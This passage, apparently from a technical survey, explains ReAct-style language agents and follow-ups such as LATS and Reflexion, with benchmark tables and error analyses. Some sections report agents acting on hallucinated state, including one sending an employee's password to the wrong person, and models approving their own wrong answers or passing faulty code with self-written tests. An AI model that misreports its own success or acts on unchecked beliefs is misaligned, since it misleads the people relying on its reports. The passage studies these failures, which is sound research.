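The ReAct agent makes the same searches. In its first thought, it plans what to look for, and in its second, it identifies Front Row from the article on the remote. `search[Front Row]` finds no article of that name but returns a list of similar titles, and the agent chooses "Front Row (software)" in its third thought. In its fourth, it uses the function keys named in that article to form an answer. Both facts in the answer are grounded in observations, but the model still relies on memory to choose the right title, since it has to know that a media program is software.

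The same loop can also produce a wrong answer to this question. The documentation of DSPy, a library for building programs around language models, shows a later ReAct agent answering that the Siri Remote can control Front Row. Only the trajectory could show whether the agent recalled the Siri Remote from memory or took it from a passage about another Apple product.

### Scores on questions and claims

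These results are from 2022 and come from a model that Google has since retired. The HotpotQA scores measure exact match and the FEVER scores measure label accuracy, both in percent.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best system trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct with PaLM-540B scored 27.4 with access to Wikipedia, two points below the same model working from memory. The gap means little, because ReAct's score was two points higher, at 29.4, in a separate run on 500 randomly chosen questions. Still, search didn't produce the large gain one might expect for questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

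Part of the reason is that Yao and colleagues deliberately chose a weak search tool. It finds articles by exact title and shows only a few sentences, which forces the model to reason about what to look up. Some dataset labels were also out of date. For a question about the size of a hotel that had since grown, ReAct found the current figure, which didn't match the label.

ReAct scored 4.6 points higher than reasoning alone on FEVER, where a false claim may differ from the truth in a single detail. One claim is that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. With reasoning only, the model states that the film was made in 2010 and labels the claim as supported. The ReAct agent reads that the film is from 2007 and refutes the claim. The acting-only agent retrieves the same article, including the date, but still labels the claim as supported. On FEVER as a whole, however, acting alone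 did beat reasoning alone.

### Which errors search removed

To see why the methods failed, Yao and colleagues sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA trajectories each from ReAct and from reasoning alone, and labelled all 200 by hand. They report the labels as shares of the correct or incorrect answers. The figures in brackets here are rough estimates for all questions, calculated by multiplying those shares by each method's overall success or failure rate.

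| Outcome | ReAct | Reasoning only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with sound reasoning and facts | 94% of correct (26% of all) | 86% of correct (25% of all) |
| Correct, with hallucinated reasoning or facts | 6% (2%) | 14% (4%) |
| Incorrect, reasoning error | 47% of incorrect (34% of all) | 16% of incorrect (11% of all) |
| Incorrect, search failure | 23% (17%) | not applicable |
| Incorrect, hallucination | 0% (0%) | 56% (40%) |
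| Marked incorrect, but only the wording differs | 29% (21%) | 28% (20%) |

With the loop, wrong answers caused by hallucinations from the base model's memory fell from about 40% of all questions to none in the sample. Accuracy did not rise, because reasoning errors and failed searches together grew from about 11% of all questions to 51%.

In one of ReAct's reasoning errors, a question about an actress in the musical *Hairspray* listed nine of the cast, and the agent started looking up those actors one at a time instead of looking up the show. In other errors, the agent repeated the same thought and action until it ran out of steps. Yao and colleagues suspect this happened because the software always took the most probable next token. When the model only reasoned, its errors were more often slips of logic. For example, it correctly recalled that Danny Green was born in 1987 and James Worthy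 in 1961, but concluded that Green was older.

Fifty trajectories per group is enough to establish the main contrast. If 28 of 50 failures are hallucinations, the true share for this model on this dataset is probably between 42% and 69%. Finding none in 50 is compatible with a true share of up to about 6%. The difference in reasoning errors is also too large to be a likely accident. But the 6% and 14% of correct answers with hallucinated support are only three and seven trajectories, and a gap that small could easily be chance. (The failure percentages for ReAct can't be exact counts out of 50 either, since those would all be even numbers.)

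The zero also depends on how the annotators applied their labels. In one trajectory that they labeled a difference of wording, the agent has to find the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an economics experiment. The agent reads the article on the game, searches for Amos Tversky, and answers "Israeli", where the dataset has "Israel-American". But the game's developers were Daniel Kahneman, Tversky's longtime collaborator, and two other colleagues. The printed trajectory omits a step, so the source of Tversky's name is uncertain, but the name looks very much like a mistake from memory that the annotators missed.

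In another trajectory, the agent relies on memory when a search fails. Asked whether the board game *San Marco* or *About Time* came out first, it finds an article about a district of Venice, and its search for *About Time* returns nothing. It then writes that *About Time* is a 2013 film and concludes that *San Marco* came first. The answer happens to match the label, and the statement about the film is true, but neither the article nor the statement is about a board game. The annotators did count this one as a hallucination.

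The sample is also limited as evidence for the inheritance claim because Yao and colleagues drew the trajectories for each method separately. The labels therefore can't show whether ReAct went wrong on the same questions that the model got wrong from memory. They also labelled no acting-only trajectories, so the fall in hallucination could be due to search alone, with the thoughts contributing little. The reasoning-only prompt also encourages the model to invent facts, because all its worked examples state facts without a source and none ends in "I don't know".

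The sample can support a narrower conclusion. On multi-step questions, giving PaLM-540B a search tool and a place to reason shifted the cause of most of its wrong answers from invented facts to failed searches and bad reasoning. Newer measurements are needed to show how large that shift would be for a current model, which knows more and has far better search.

### Two rules for combining memory and search

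Since memory and search failed in different ways, Yao and colleagues tried combining them. Their method for answering from memory was self-consistency, in which the model reasons through the question 21 times with some randomness and the most common answer is used. This scored 33.4 on HotpotQA and 60.4 on FEVER without search.

Under the first rule, the system starts with search and falls back on the vote if ReAct has not finished within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. This scored 35.1 on HotpotQA and 62.0 on FEVER. Letting ReAct run longer would not have helped much, since fewer than 1% of its correct HotpotQA answers took all seven steps.

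Under the second rule, the model first answers from memory several times. If the most common answer gets fewer than half the votes, the system runs ReAct instead. This scored 34.2 on HotpotQA and 64.6 on FEVER, the best FEVER result of any prompting method in the paper. Both combinations could match the 21-sample vote with three to five samples.

Starting from memory works as long as the samples disagree when the model has not learned the correct answer. If the model is guessing, the samples will probably differ, so the vote splits and the system searches Wikipedia. But the samples may well agree on a popular myth. If 11 of the 21 repeat it, the system accepts it without searching. The rule therefore leaves in place the falsehoods that the model has learned well.

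Starting with search misses a different kind of error. The fallback runs only when the agent fails to finish, so if the agent confidently finishes with a fact about the wrong psychologist, its answer is not checked.

### Thoughts in the kitchen and the shop

In household and shopping tasks, the ReAct agent and the acting-only agent both observe their surroundings, so comparing them isolates the effect of the thoughts. On ALFWorld, ReAct completed 71% of tasks, compared with 45% for acting alone. On WebShop, it bought a fully matching product 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for acting alone.

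The ALFWorld figures are each method's best result from six sets of worked examples. ReAct averaged 57%. Yao and colleagues report an average relative gain of 62% over acting alone, so acting alone must have averaged roughly 35%. They also compare ReAct with BUTLER, an agent that learned from 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task and reached 37%. That comparison is a little generous to ReAct, because they left out a small GPT-2 model that had done much better than BUTLER after training on 3,553 tasks. They excluded it because it had trained on all the task types together.

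The task of putting a clean knife on a countertop shows how written thoughts can help an agent. The acting-only agent picks up a knife, goes to a countertop, and tries to clean the knife in the sink without first going there. The reply is "Nothing happens", and the agent repeats the same few commands until the end. After picking up the knife, the ReAct agent writes that it must next go to the sink, and then goes there.

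How much a reminder helps depends on its content. In a second comparison, Yao and colleagues tested ReAct against an imitation of Inner Monologue, a robot-planning system that Huang and colleagues had published earlier in 2022. That system's "monologue" consists mainly of feedback about the state of the surroundings and what remains to be done. In the imitation, the model could use thoughts only to break down the goal and state the current subgoal. It could not use them to decide that a subgoal was complete, choose the next one, or guess from general knowledge where an object might be. The best version of the imitation completed 53% of tasks, compared with ReAct's 71%, though it did better on the cleaning tasks (68% against 58%).

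On the knife task, this agent writes several times that it needs to find "a clean knife". It picks up a knife, puts it on the countertop without washing it, and then repeatedly tries to put it there again. No observation had described the knife as clean. Yao and colleagues suggest that the wording of the thought led the model to treat the knife as already clean. If so, the agent's own text introduced the error about its surroundings.

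Yao and colleagues also changed thoughts directly. In a failed ALFWorld task that involved fetching keychains, a person deleted a false sentence from the agent's 17th action and added hints to its 23rd. The agent then completed the task without any change to its weights. They present this as a way for people to correct an agent by editing a few words. It is also evidence, though not very strong, that a false thought can cause a failure, because it is one case and the hints may have helped as much as the deletion.

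A false thought doesn't always lead to a wrong action or answer, though. In a WebShop task, the ReAct agent has to buy a sixteen-pack of apple-cinnamon banana chips. It writes that a product with a pack of 6 "seems good to buy", but then selects the pack of 16 and gets full marks. In the HotpotQA sample, the model, using reasoning alone, concluded that Vanderbilt University was older than Emory but still gave the correct answer, Emory.

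Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, questioned whether the thoughts were responsible for ReAct's success at all. They repeated the ALFWorld experiment on newer models and varied the worked examples. In one version they put all the thoughts at the beginning. In a placebo version they replaced thoughts with empty encouragement, such as advice to take a deep breath. In another, both examples showed a different type of household task from the one the agent had to do. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

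| Model | Acting only | ReAct | Thoughts first | Placebo | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

When the examples came from a different task, every model's score fell below 10%, even though up to 80% of the actions are common to all the tasks. This is good evidence that the models were largely copying the sequence of steps in the examples. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms ("cupboard" for "cabinet") cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 27.6% to 1.6%, though GPT-3.5-Instruct's hardly changed.

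The evidence about thoughts is more mixed than the paper's conclusion implies. GPT-4 did far better without them, but GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude Opus did better with them. The placebo cut Claude Opus's success rate from 56.6% to 30%, so the content of the thoughts did matter for that model. GPT-4 and Claude Opus attempted only 60 tasks per prompt, so differences of less than about 18 points could be chance. Putting the thoughts first also tests their placement, since the agent still has them.

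Bhambri and colleagues' WebShop results are harder to draw conclusions from. No model succeeded more than 8% of the time with any prompt, compared with PaLM's 40%. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the examples no longer resembled the tasks because they chose the shopping requests at random. But Yao and colleagues also used a single example for 500 different requests, so some other difference in the set-up seems at least as likely to explain the low success rates.

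They found that after writing a thought, GPT-3.5-Instruct chose an invalid action 40% of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo about 80%. For models of that generation, the written reasoning did not reliably predict the agent's next action. A false sentence in a trajectory therefore does not prove that the sentence caused the failure.

### From worked examples to trained tool use

Yao and colleagues had already tried to remove the dependence on worked examples. They collected 3,000 trajectories in which ReAct with PaLM-540B answered a HotpotQA question correctly, and used them to fine-tune (train further) PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters. They did the same for the other three methods.

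With only worked examples in the prompt, ReAct performed worst of the four methods on the smaller models, apparently because reasoning and acting are hard to learn together from a prompt. After fine-tuning, it performed best. The 8-billion-parameter model with fine-tuned ReAct beat every prompted method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the 62-billion-parameter model with fine-tuned ReAct beat every prompted method on PaLM-540B.

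Fine-tuning on answers alone, or on answers with reasoning, worked much worse. Those models degraded early, so their training stopped after 1,000 or 2,000 steps, while the models that searched trained for 4,000 steps and generally benefited from more training. Yao and colleagues argue that training on answers teaches a model particular facts, some of them possibly hallucinated, while training on searches teaches it a procedure. This makes sense if most of the facts are arbitrary. Learning whom Milhouse was named after doesn't help a model answer questions about the Apple Remote, but learning to run `lookup` when a paragraph lacks the needed fact helps with both.

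Selecting training trajectories by their final answer lets through some that are right only by luck, like the *San Marco* example, and this flaw matters for later methods. If the 6% rate from the hand-labelled sample applied here, about 180 of the 3,000 trajectories would have contained hallucinated reasoning or facts, and the smaller models would have learned from them.

Developers now train models to reason and call tools before anyone builds an agent on them. Some of this training is still imitation of good trajectories, but much of it is reinforcement learning, which, according to *Beyond ReAct* (2025), teaches the strategy of tool use as well as the syntax. *Are Tools Always Beneficial?* (2026) similarly criticises prompted ReAct because a prompt can lead a model to call a tool but doesn't test whether a correct answer required the call.

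In native tool calling, the developer gives the model a list of tools, and the model writes a structured record containing a tool's name and arguments. The model doesn't need a worked example with the words "Thought" and "Action". The exact format varies by model, and the two external test suites in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) use each model's own format.

When native calling was newer, it could make a model better at choosing tools but worse at filling in their arguments. *Live API-Bench* (2025) compared GPT-4o using its native format with the same model following a written prompt. On one set of database tasks, the native format raised its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) for choosing the right tools from 0.20 to 0.66, but lowered its score for filling in their arguments from 0.71 to 0.42. The model completed 3% of the tasks either way.

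By 2026, the plain agent and ReAct had swapped positions. In *Turbo Harness* (2026), the default agent is a basic tool-calling loop with no examples, and ReAct is a variant that adds demonstrations and an explicit instruction to write a thought with each action. ReAct prompts still appear in teaching material. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical one with the original three tools, search, lookup and finish. It replaces the worked examples with rules, including "Never guess - verify with tools", an instruction that was not in PaLM-540B's prompts.

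The loop has changed little since ReAct. According to an anonymous set of notes on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex's records correspond almost one for one to ReAct's: reasoning items are thoughts, function calls are actions, and function-call outputs are observations. The harness sends the accumulated history back to the model at each step, as in the pseudocode. In *TIMA* (2026), an agent working on the old Apple Remote question closes a block of reasoning, then writes a search for the remote's original program between a pair of tags. Reflexion, which has an agent write notes on its failed attempts, and tree search, which explores several continuations before choosing one, build on the same cycle.

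A thought still brings back no observation, so a false one can still enter the context with nothing to contradict it. The way an attempt ends has changed more. PaLM-540B had to write `finish[answer]` to end one. In a native loop, the attempt usually ends when the model replies without calling a tool, and in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* the model is instructed to answer directly if no available tool applies. If the base model is confident of a false answer, the agent can therefore give that answer at the first step without using its search tool.

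## Planning ahead and learning from failed attempts

A ReAct-style agent chooses one action at a time without comparing different routes to its goal, and when an attempt fails, nothing carries over to the next one. Developers have tried to address these limits by having the agent write a full plan before it acts, search over several possible trajectories, or retry a failed task with written notes on what went wrong. Each method requires the base model to predict, evaluate or diagnose as well as act, so its factual errors can affect more steps.

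### Writing the whole plan first

In a plan-then-execute design, the model lists every step before it takes the first one, and a program then carries out the steps in order. For the earlier question about what else can control the program that Apple designed the Apple Remote for, the plan might be:

```
E1 = search[Apple Remote]
E2 = the program that E1 names
E3 = search[E2]
answer = the other device that E3 names
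```

E1, E2 and E3 are blanks that the program fills in as results arrive. This can use fewer tokens than ReAct, which sends the whole growing history to the model at every step. But the model writes the plan with only the question in its context, so any fact in the plan that isn't in the question comes from parametric knowledge. A model that wrongly recalls that Apple designed the remote for Apple TV may leave out the first two lines and start with `search[Apple TV]`. The plan above avoids that error by leaving blank the name of the program the remote was designed for, so a false belief does less damage there than in a plan that states the facts it should look up.

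A fixed plan also works poorly when a step returns an unexpected result. In the ReAct run, `search[Front Row]` found no article and returned a list of similar titles, and the plan above has no step for choosing among them. If the system lets the model rewrite the remaining steps after each unexpected result, it works much like ReAct.

ReAct agents also write plans in their thoughts. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes an ALFWorld trajectory in which the task is to examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent splits the task into two subgoals, finding and taking a mug and then finding and using a lamp. It guesses that the mug may be in a drawer and searches the drawers before finding the mug on desk 1, beside a lamp. But the lamp belongs to the second subgoal, so the agent starts a new search and lists places where a lamp might be, including two side tables that aren't in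 the room. It then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, writes that it has found one, and tries twice to use it.

The guess about drawers was reasonable and added only a few steps. The side tables probably came from general knowledge about bedrooms or from the worked examples. The last error is different because the agent had already seen the lamp and lost track of where it was.

### Searching over alternative trajectories

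*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from Go-playing programs, to language agents. Its system, LATS, repeats six operations on a tree in which each node is a partial trajectory, consisting of the question plus the actions and observations so far.

Selection starts at the root and moves down the tree, at each level taking the child $s$ with the highest value of

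$$\mathrm{UCT}(s) = V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}.$$

$V(s)$ is the current estimate of how promising the branch is, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to it, and $N(p)$ is the number of visits to its parent. The second term is larger for branches that the search has rarely visited. The weight $w$ is 1 in the main experiments.

In expansion, the model samples five possible next actions from the selected node, and the environment returns an observation for each. Evaluation then gives each new node a value,

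$$V(s) = \lambda\,\mathrm{LM}(s) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{SC}(s).$$

$\mathrm{LM}(s)$ is a score the same model writes after reasoning about the trajectory so far. $\mathrm{SC}(s)$ is a self-consistency score, which is higher for actions the model sampled more than once. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 on HotpotQA and 0.8 on WebShop. Simulation continues from the highest-valued node until the attempt ends in an answer or a purchase, which earns a reward $r$. Backpropagation adds one to the visit count $N$ of every node on the path and changes its value to $(V_{\text{old}}(N-1)+r)/N$. If the attempt failed, the model writes a reflection on it, which it can read in later attempts.

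Suppose that the five samples for the Apple Remote question contain `search[Apple TV]` three times and `search[Apple Remote]` twice, and that the model scores the resulting states 0.8 and 0.6. If the self-consistency score is simply the share of samples, the two values are $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$ and $0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.5$. Visit counts start at one and $\ln 1 = 0$, so on the first pass the values alone decide and the search follows the Apple TV branch. It ends in a wrong answer, with a reward of 0. The branch's value drops to $(0.7 \times 1 + 0)/2 = 0.35$, and the counts for that branch and the root rise to 2. At the next selection step,

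$$\mathrm{UCT}(\text{Apple TV}) = 0.35 + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}} = 0.94, \qquad \mathrm{UCT}(\text{Apple Remote}) = 0.5 + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{1}} = 1.33,$$

so the search switches to the right article.

Both parts of the initial value depend on the base model. If the model associates the remote with Apple TV, it will probably propose that search more often and score it higher. The reward of 0 that corrected the search came from the environment. If the model's own estimate of 0.7 had been used as the reward, the branch's UCT would have been 1.29. The search would still have tried the other branch next, but the Apple TV answer would have stayed ranked first unless the article on the remote raised the model's score for the other branch.

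Zhou and colleagues ran the experiments with GPT-3.5 on 100 HotpotQA questions and 50 WebShop requests. All figures are percentages except the WebShop score, which is out of 100.

| Method | HotpotQA, exact match | WebShop, score | WebShop, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, one attempt | 32 | 53.8 | 28 |
| ReAct, best of many attempts | 38 | 59.1 | 32 |
| Reflexion | 51 | 64.2 | 35 |
| LATS | 63 | 75.9 | 38 |
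| LATS without access to Wikipedia | 62 | | |
| LATS without the model's evaluation of states | 37 | | |

On HotpotQA, the environment told every agent whether its answer was correct, and LATS could make up to 50 attempts. The version of LATS that worked purely from memory scored 62%, almost the same as the version that could consult Wikipedia, so most of the improvement over ReAct can't have come from finding better evidence. Repeated attempts with feedback on correctness aren't enough to explain it either, since 50 separate ReAct attempts reached only 38%. Without the model's evaluation of unfinished attempts, the LATS score fell by 26 points.

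On WebShop, LATS's 38% success rate amounts to 19 correct purchases out of 50, only five more than a single ReAct attempt. LATS also needs an environment that it can return to an earlier state. In the simulated shop, it can buy up to 30 products for one request and learn its reward for each, which no real customer would accept.

A search that discards branches permanently is more vulnerable to a bad evaluation. *PAC-CF* (2026) gives an example from the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8. Dividing 8 by 8 leaves 4, 7 and 1, and $4 \times (7-1) = 24$. But the evaluator scores this first move lowest of three candidates, although the other two can't lead to 24. A search that prunes the lowest-scored move can no longer solve the puzzle. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of LATS that pruned low-value branches, and it scored 42% on HotpotQA, compared with 63% for the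 full system.

### Retrying after a written reflection

Reflexion retries the whole task instead of searching a tree. An actor, usually a ReAct agent, attempts the task, and an evaluator judges the attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory and the verdict and writes a short explanation of what to do differently. The program stores this reflection, resets the environment and starts again with the reflection in the context. It keeps only the last one to three reflections so that the context doesn't grow too long.

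The evaluator differs between tasks. In ALFWorld, the environment reports only whether the task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues used a rule to detect failure. The program stops an attempt and prompts the agent to reflect if the agent has repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or has taken more than 30 actions. On HotpotQA, the evaluator checks whether each answer matches the reference answer and gives the agent the result. For programming tasks, the model writes its own unit tests and runs its code against them.

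Reflexion completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. In a fair comparison, a ReAct agent that could also retry tasks but wrote no reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished 22 points lower. ReAct's 71% success rate is not comparable because it came from one attempt at each task.

The mug task shows that a reflection can help even when its diagnosis is wrong. After the failure, the model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent went to desk 1, picked up the mug and then switched on the lamp, succeeding with the same order that the model had blamed for the failure. Shinn and colleagues say that the model recognised its mistake in the reflection, but the useful part seems to have been the lamp's location, which the agent had observed.

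A wrong diagnosis of a failure is more harmful when the reflection contains no new facts. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested eight models on open-ended tasks. Reflection raised every model's pass rate, but 85% of 567 reflection attempts repeated the original type of failure.

On 100 HotpotQA questions, Reflexion raised a ReAct agent's accuracy from 39% to 51% with GPT-4 and from 30% to 55% with the older text-davinci-003. Without reflections, agents that retried the questions they had failed solved none of them. When the agent already had the right paragraphs, written reflections added 8 points over showing it only its previous trajectory.

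Telling an agent that its answer is wrong gives it a large hint, though. If a question asks which of two bands formed first, "incorrect" reveals the answer, so the agent can correct itself without understanding the evidence any better.

Reflexion did not help on WebShop. Shinn and colleagues ran it on 100 requests and stopped after four rounds because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were of little use. They suggest that shopping requires more varied exploration than the agent could manage.

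### Where the signal of success comes from

The HotpotQA experiments with LATS and Reflexion all used the reference answers, so they can't show how much of the improvement would remain without them. Andrade, Cha and colleagues made that comparison in *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), using VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images. Their agent retried tasks in the style of Reflexion, with different judges deciding whether each attempt had succeeded. The success rate rose by up to 21 percentage points over three rounds when the benchmark's checking scripts were the judge, but it hardly improved when an ordinary model was.

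This happened because model judges approved too many failures. The weakest judge in the study caught only 34% of failed attempts on web and desktop tasks, while GPT-5 caught 78%. When a judge approves a failed attempt, the agent has no reason to reflect on it. Andrade and colleagues then had the judge describe a good attempt before seeing the trajectory. The agent then gained up to 10 points from retrying, about half its gain with the checking scripts. Nearly all of the benefit of retrying on these tasks therefore depended on the quality of the verdict. These models are from 2025, and the stronger ones were clearly better judges, so the gap is probably smaller now.

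Agents still have to interpret the feedback they get from the environment, and *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) reports that they judged their own success poorly even after reading it. Training with outcome rewards, which score only the final result of a trajectory, made them better at the tasks but hardly improved these judgments. Adding a reward for calibration did improve the judgments.

Programming is a middle case, because the model writes the tests but a real interpreter runs them. With self-written tests, LATS raised GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 80.1% to 92.7%, so search doesn't always need externally supplied tests. Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion with parts removed on 50 difficult Rust problems. The base model solved 60% and full Reflexion solved 68%. Reflection without tests solved 52%, apparently because the agent could not detect when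 its program was already correct and broke it with further edits. Each version differed from the base model by only four problems, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

The tests a model writes can also be wrong in the same way as its program. A model that misreads what a function should return may write a faulty function and a test that expects the faulty result. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16% of the solutions that passed the model's own tests were incorrect, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score on MBPP from 80% to 77%.

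### When the same model proposes and evaluates

A model checking its own answers catches far fewer errors if it tends to approve its own mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 30 of 100 answers wrong. A checker that misses 30% of errors, regardless of their source, leaves 9 wrong answers undetected. If it misses 70% of the agent's errors because it makes the same ones, 21 go undetected.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this shared error directly in *Verification Mirage*, using questions about medical images. Six open models with up to about 8 billion parameters answered the questions. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them. Every model accepted its own errors more readily than the others' errors. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how believable each model's errors were, the odds of accepting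 a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when it was the judge's own. A judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept 78% of its own at the lower ratio and 93% at the higher one.

Seeing the proposed answer might have biased the judges, so Jin and colleagues also had the models answer again without it. In 79% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the same error or was compatible with it. This comes close to testing for inheritance, because it checks whether the same mistake on the same item reappears in a separate call. The evidence is limited because the models are small and many of their errors are misreadings of images, not false facts from memory.

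Results for stronger models are more mixed. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct, whichever model had written it. All three caught the weakest model's errors more easily, so a strong model's mistakes may be hard for any judge to spot. Andrade and colleagues likewise found that judges were too lenient towards agents built on other companies' models. Using a different model as the judge removes one source of shared error, but the judge can still be too lenient.

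One reason for shared error may be that a model's own mistakes are the wrong answers most plausible to it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave a model wrong answers that it had not produced. The model accepted 31% of the most plausible ones, 11% of the less plausible ones and 2% of those unrelated to the question. A model can therefore accept a wrong answer even when it didn't produce it.

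There is also good evidence that an evaluator need not share every error. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained open models on invented facts, such as that the substance Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. During training, the models could recognise a fact before they could state it. Larger commercial models showed a similar pattern with share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. An evaluator can therefore sometimes reject a wrong guess about a fact the model has half learned.

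When the researchers then changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. An agent's evaluator may therefore approve a plan that relies on outdated information, even though the same model would give the current answer if asked. Together with the results on plausibility, this suggests that self-evaluation is better at catching guesses than at catching falsehoods the model has learned well.

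### False beliefs and lost state

Wrong actions are hard to trace to false beliefs in an open environment, because researchers often can't tell what the agent should have known. *MIRAGE-Bench* solves this by testing models on single decisions with a fixed context. It ran agents in six existing environments, including websites, a simulated company and software repositories, and selected steps where something could prompt a mistake and the context held enough information to avoid it. It saved everything the agent could see at each of these steps and gave it to the models under test, which had to produce only the next action.

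An action counts as a hallucination if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the attempt or the current observation. In one case, an agent had to send passwords to two employees, Mike and then Mark. It wrote a badly formed command to open Mark's chat, so Mike's chat stayed open, but the agent assumed the command had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. In another case, a colleague asked which department had organised a meeting. The context didn't include the answer, but DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was Engineering, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user.

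Hallucination rates on the complete runs ranged from 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44% for Llama 3.1 70B. The rates depended heavily on the situation. GPT-4o hallucinated in 59% of cases where the user's goal was impossible and in none where a pop-up appeared. The test covered only moments selected as risky, so these rates don't show how often agents hallucinate in ordinary use. The judge was another model, o4-mini, which agreed with human labels 76% of the time, so small gaps between models mean little. The test also excluded failures caused by a lack of domain knowledge, so it measures inherited factual errors less well than its rates suggest.

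*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) went further and used environments whose true state a program tracks at every moment. The environments were grid-based rooms with doors, fires and floods; chess positions; and records of an agent working in a Linux terminal. Models answered questions about each environment, and a program checked the answers, so no human or model had to judge them. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for two models that reasoned before answering, both of which now have successors.

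| What the question required | GPT-5.5, grid | GPT-5.5, terminal | Claude Opus 4.6, grid | Claude Opus 4.6, terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading something in view | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| Remembering earlier observations | 5.9 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Working out causes or effects | 25.3 | 0.9 | 25.2 | 10.4 |
| Recognising that the answer is unknown | 0.1 | 23.1 | 3.4 | 39.4 |

Strong models rarely misread what was in front of them. In the grid, they had the most trouble predicting what would happen next, such as which tiles would be passable after a flood spread. An agent needs this skill to plan. In the terminal, their most common error was giving a definite answer when the record didn't contain one, which resembles the guessing that ordinary benchmarks reward.

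Few of the grid errors can be false beliefs about the real world, because the rooms are invented. On one level, objects drift along a river, and models tended to repeat the positions on an old notice board instead of working out where the objects had moved. A chess test separates knowledge from tracking even more clearly. The model saw only a long list of moves and had to answer questions about the game. GPT-5.5 answered all 48 questions correctly when it could reason first, but got 41 wrong when it couldn't. It presumably knew the rules both times, but couldn't keep track of the pieces without written steps.

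Closed-book questions can reveal an agent's false beliefs, which exist before the task begins, but not that the agent has forgotten where it saw a lamp, because the lamp's location appears only in the trajectory. A search engine can correct a false belief about the Apple Remote, while an agent that has lost track of what it saw needs a better record of its observations.

Retrying a task doesn't reliably stop an agent from losing track of its situation, however. According to Shinn and colleagues, a common error in failed ALFWorld attempts was that the agent believed it was holding an object it had never picked up. When agents retried without reflections, the share of tasks that failed through hallucination stayed at about 22%. The agent may have inherited from its base model a tendency to lose track of such things, which returns on every attempt. It can't have inherited the false statement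 about the object, since no training text describes that particular room.

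## Learning when to call a tool

An agent can't look up every statement it makes, so it has to judge which ones it already knows. A confident false belief prevents the search that would correct it. For example, an agent that is wrongly sure Apple designed its remote for Apple TV has no reason to check.

### When a search is worth its cost

Suppose a belief has probability $p$ of being wrong, an error would cost $C$, and a search costs $k$. If searching always reveals the right answer, the agent should search when

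$$pC > k.$$

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives realistic values for $k$, based on typical commercial prices. A search call costs as much as writing 500 tokens, and reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one. A search that returns 2,000 tokens therefore costs about as much as writing 1,000 tokens. If an error costs 20 times as much as the search, the agent should search whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%.

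An agent that needs 100 facts might have a 1% chance of being wrong on each of 60 and a 40% chance on each of the other 40. If it is calibrated, it looks up the 40 uncertain facts and relies on memory for the rest, making 0.6 errors on average. If each error counts as 20 searches, the expected combined penalty for searches and errors is $40 + 0.6 \times 20 = 52$ searches.

An overconfident agent with the same knowledge might estimate a 3% chance of error on each of the 40 uncertain facts. That is below the threshold, so it never searches. It makes 16.6 errors on average, for a total cost of 332, while an agent that looked up all 100 facts regardless of confidence would have a cost of only 100.

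Searches can also fail. If the agent would still be wrong with probability $p'$ after searching, the condition becomes $(p-p')C > k$. For some questions a search engine returns misleading pages and $p'$ is higher than $p$, so the agent should rely on memory even if $k = 0$.

### Rare facts and misleading paragraphs

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured what models remember and how often retrieval misleads them. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by putting facts from the database Wikidata into templates such as "In what city was [subj] born?" They measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views.

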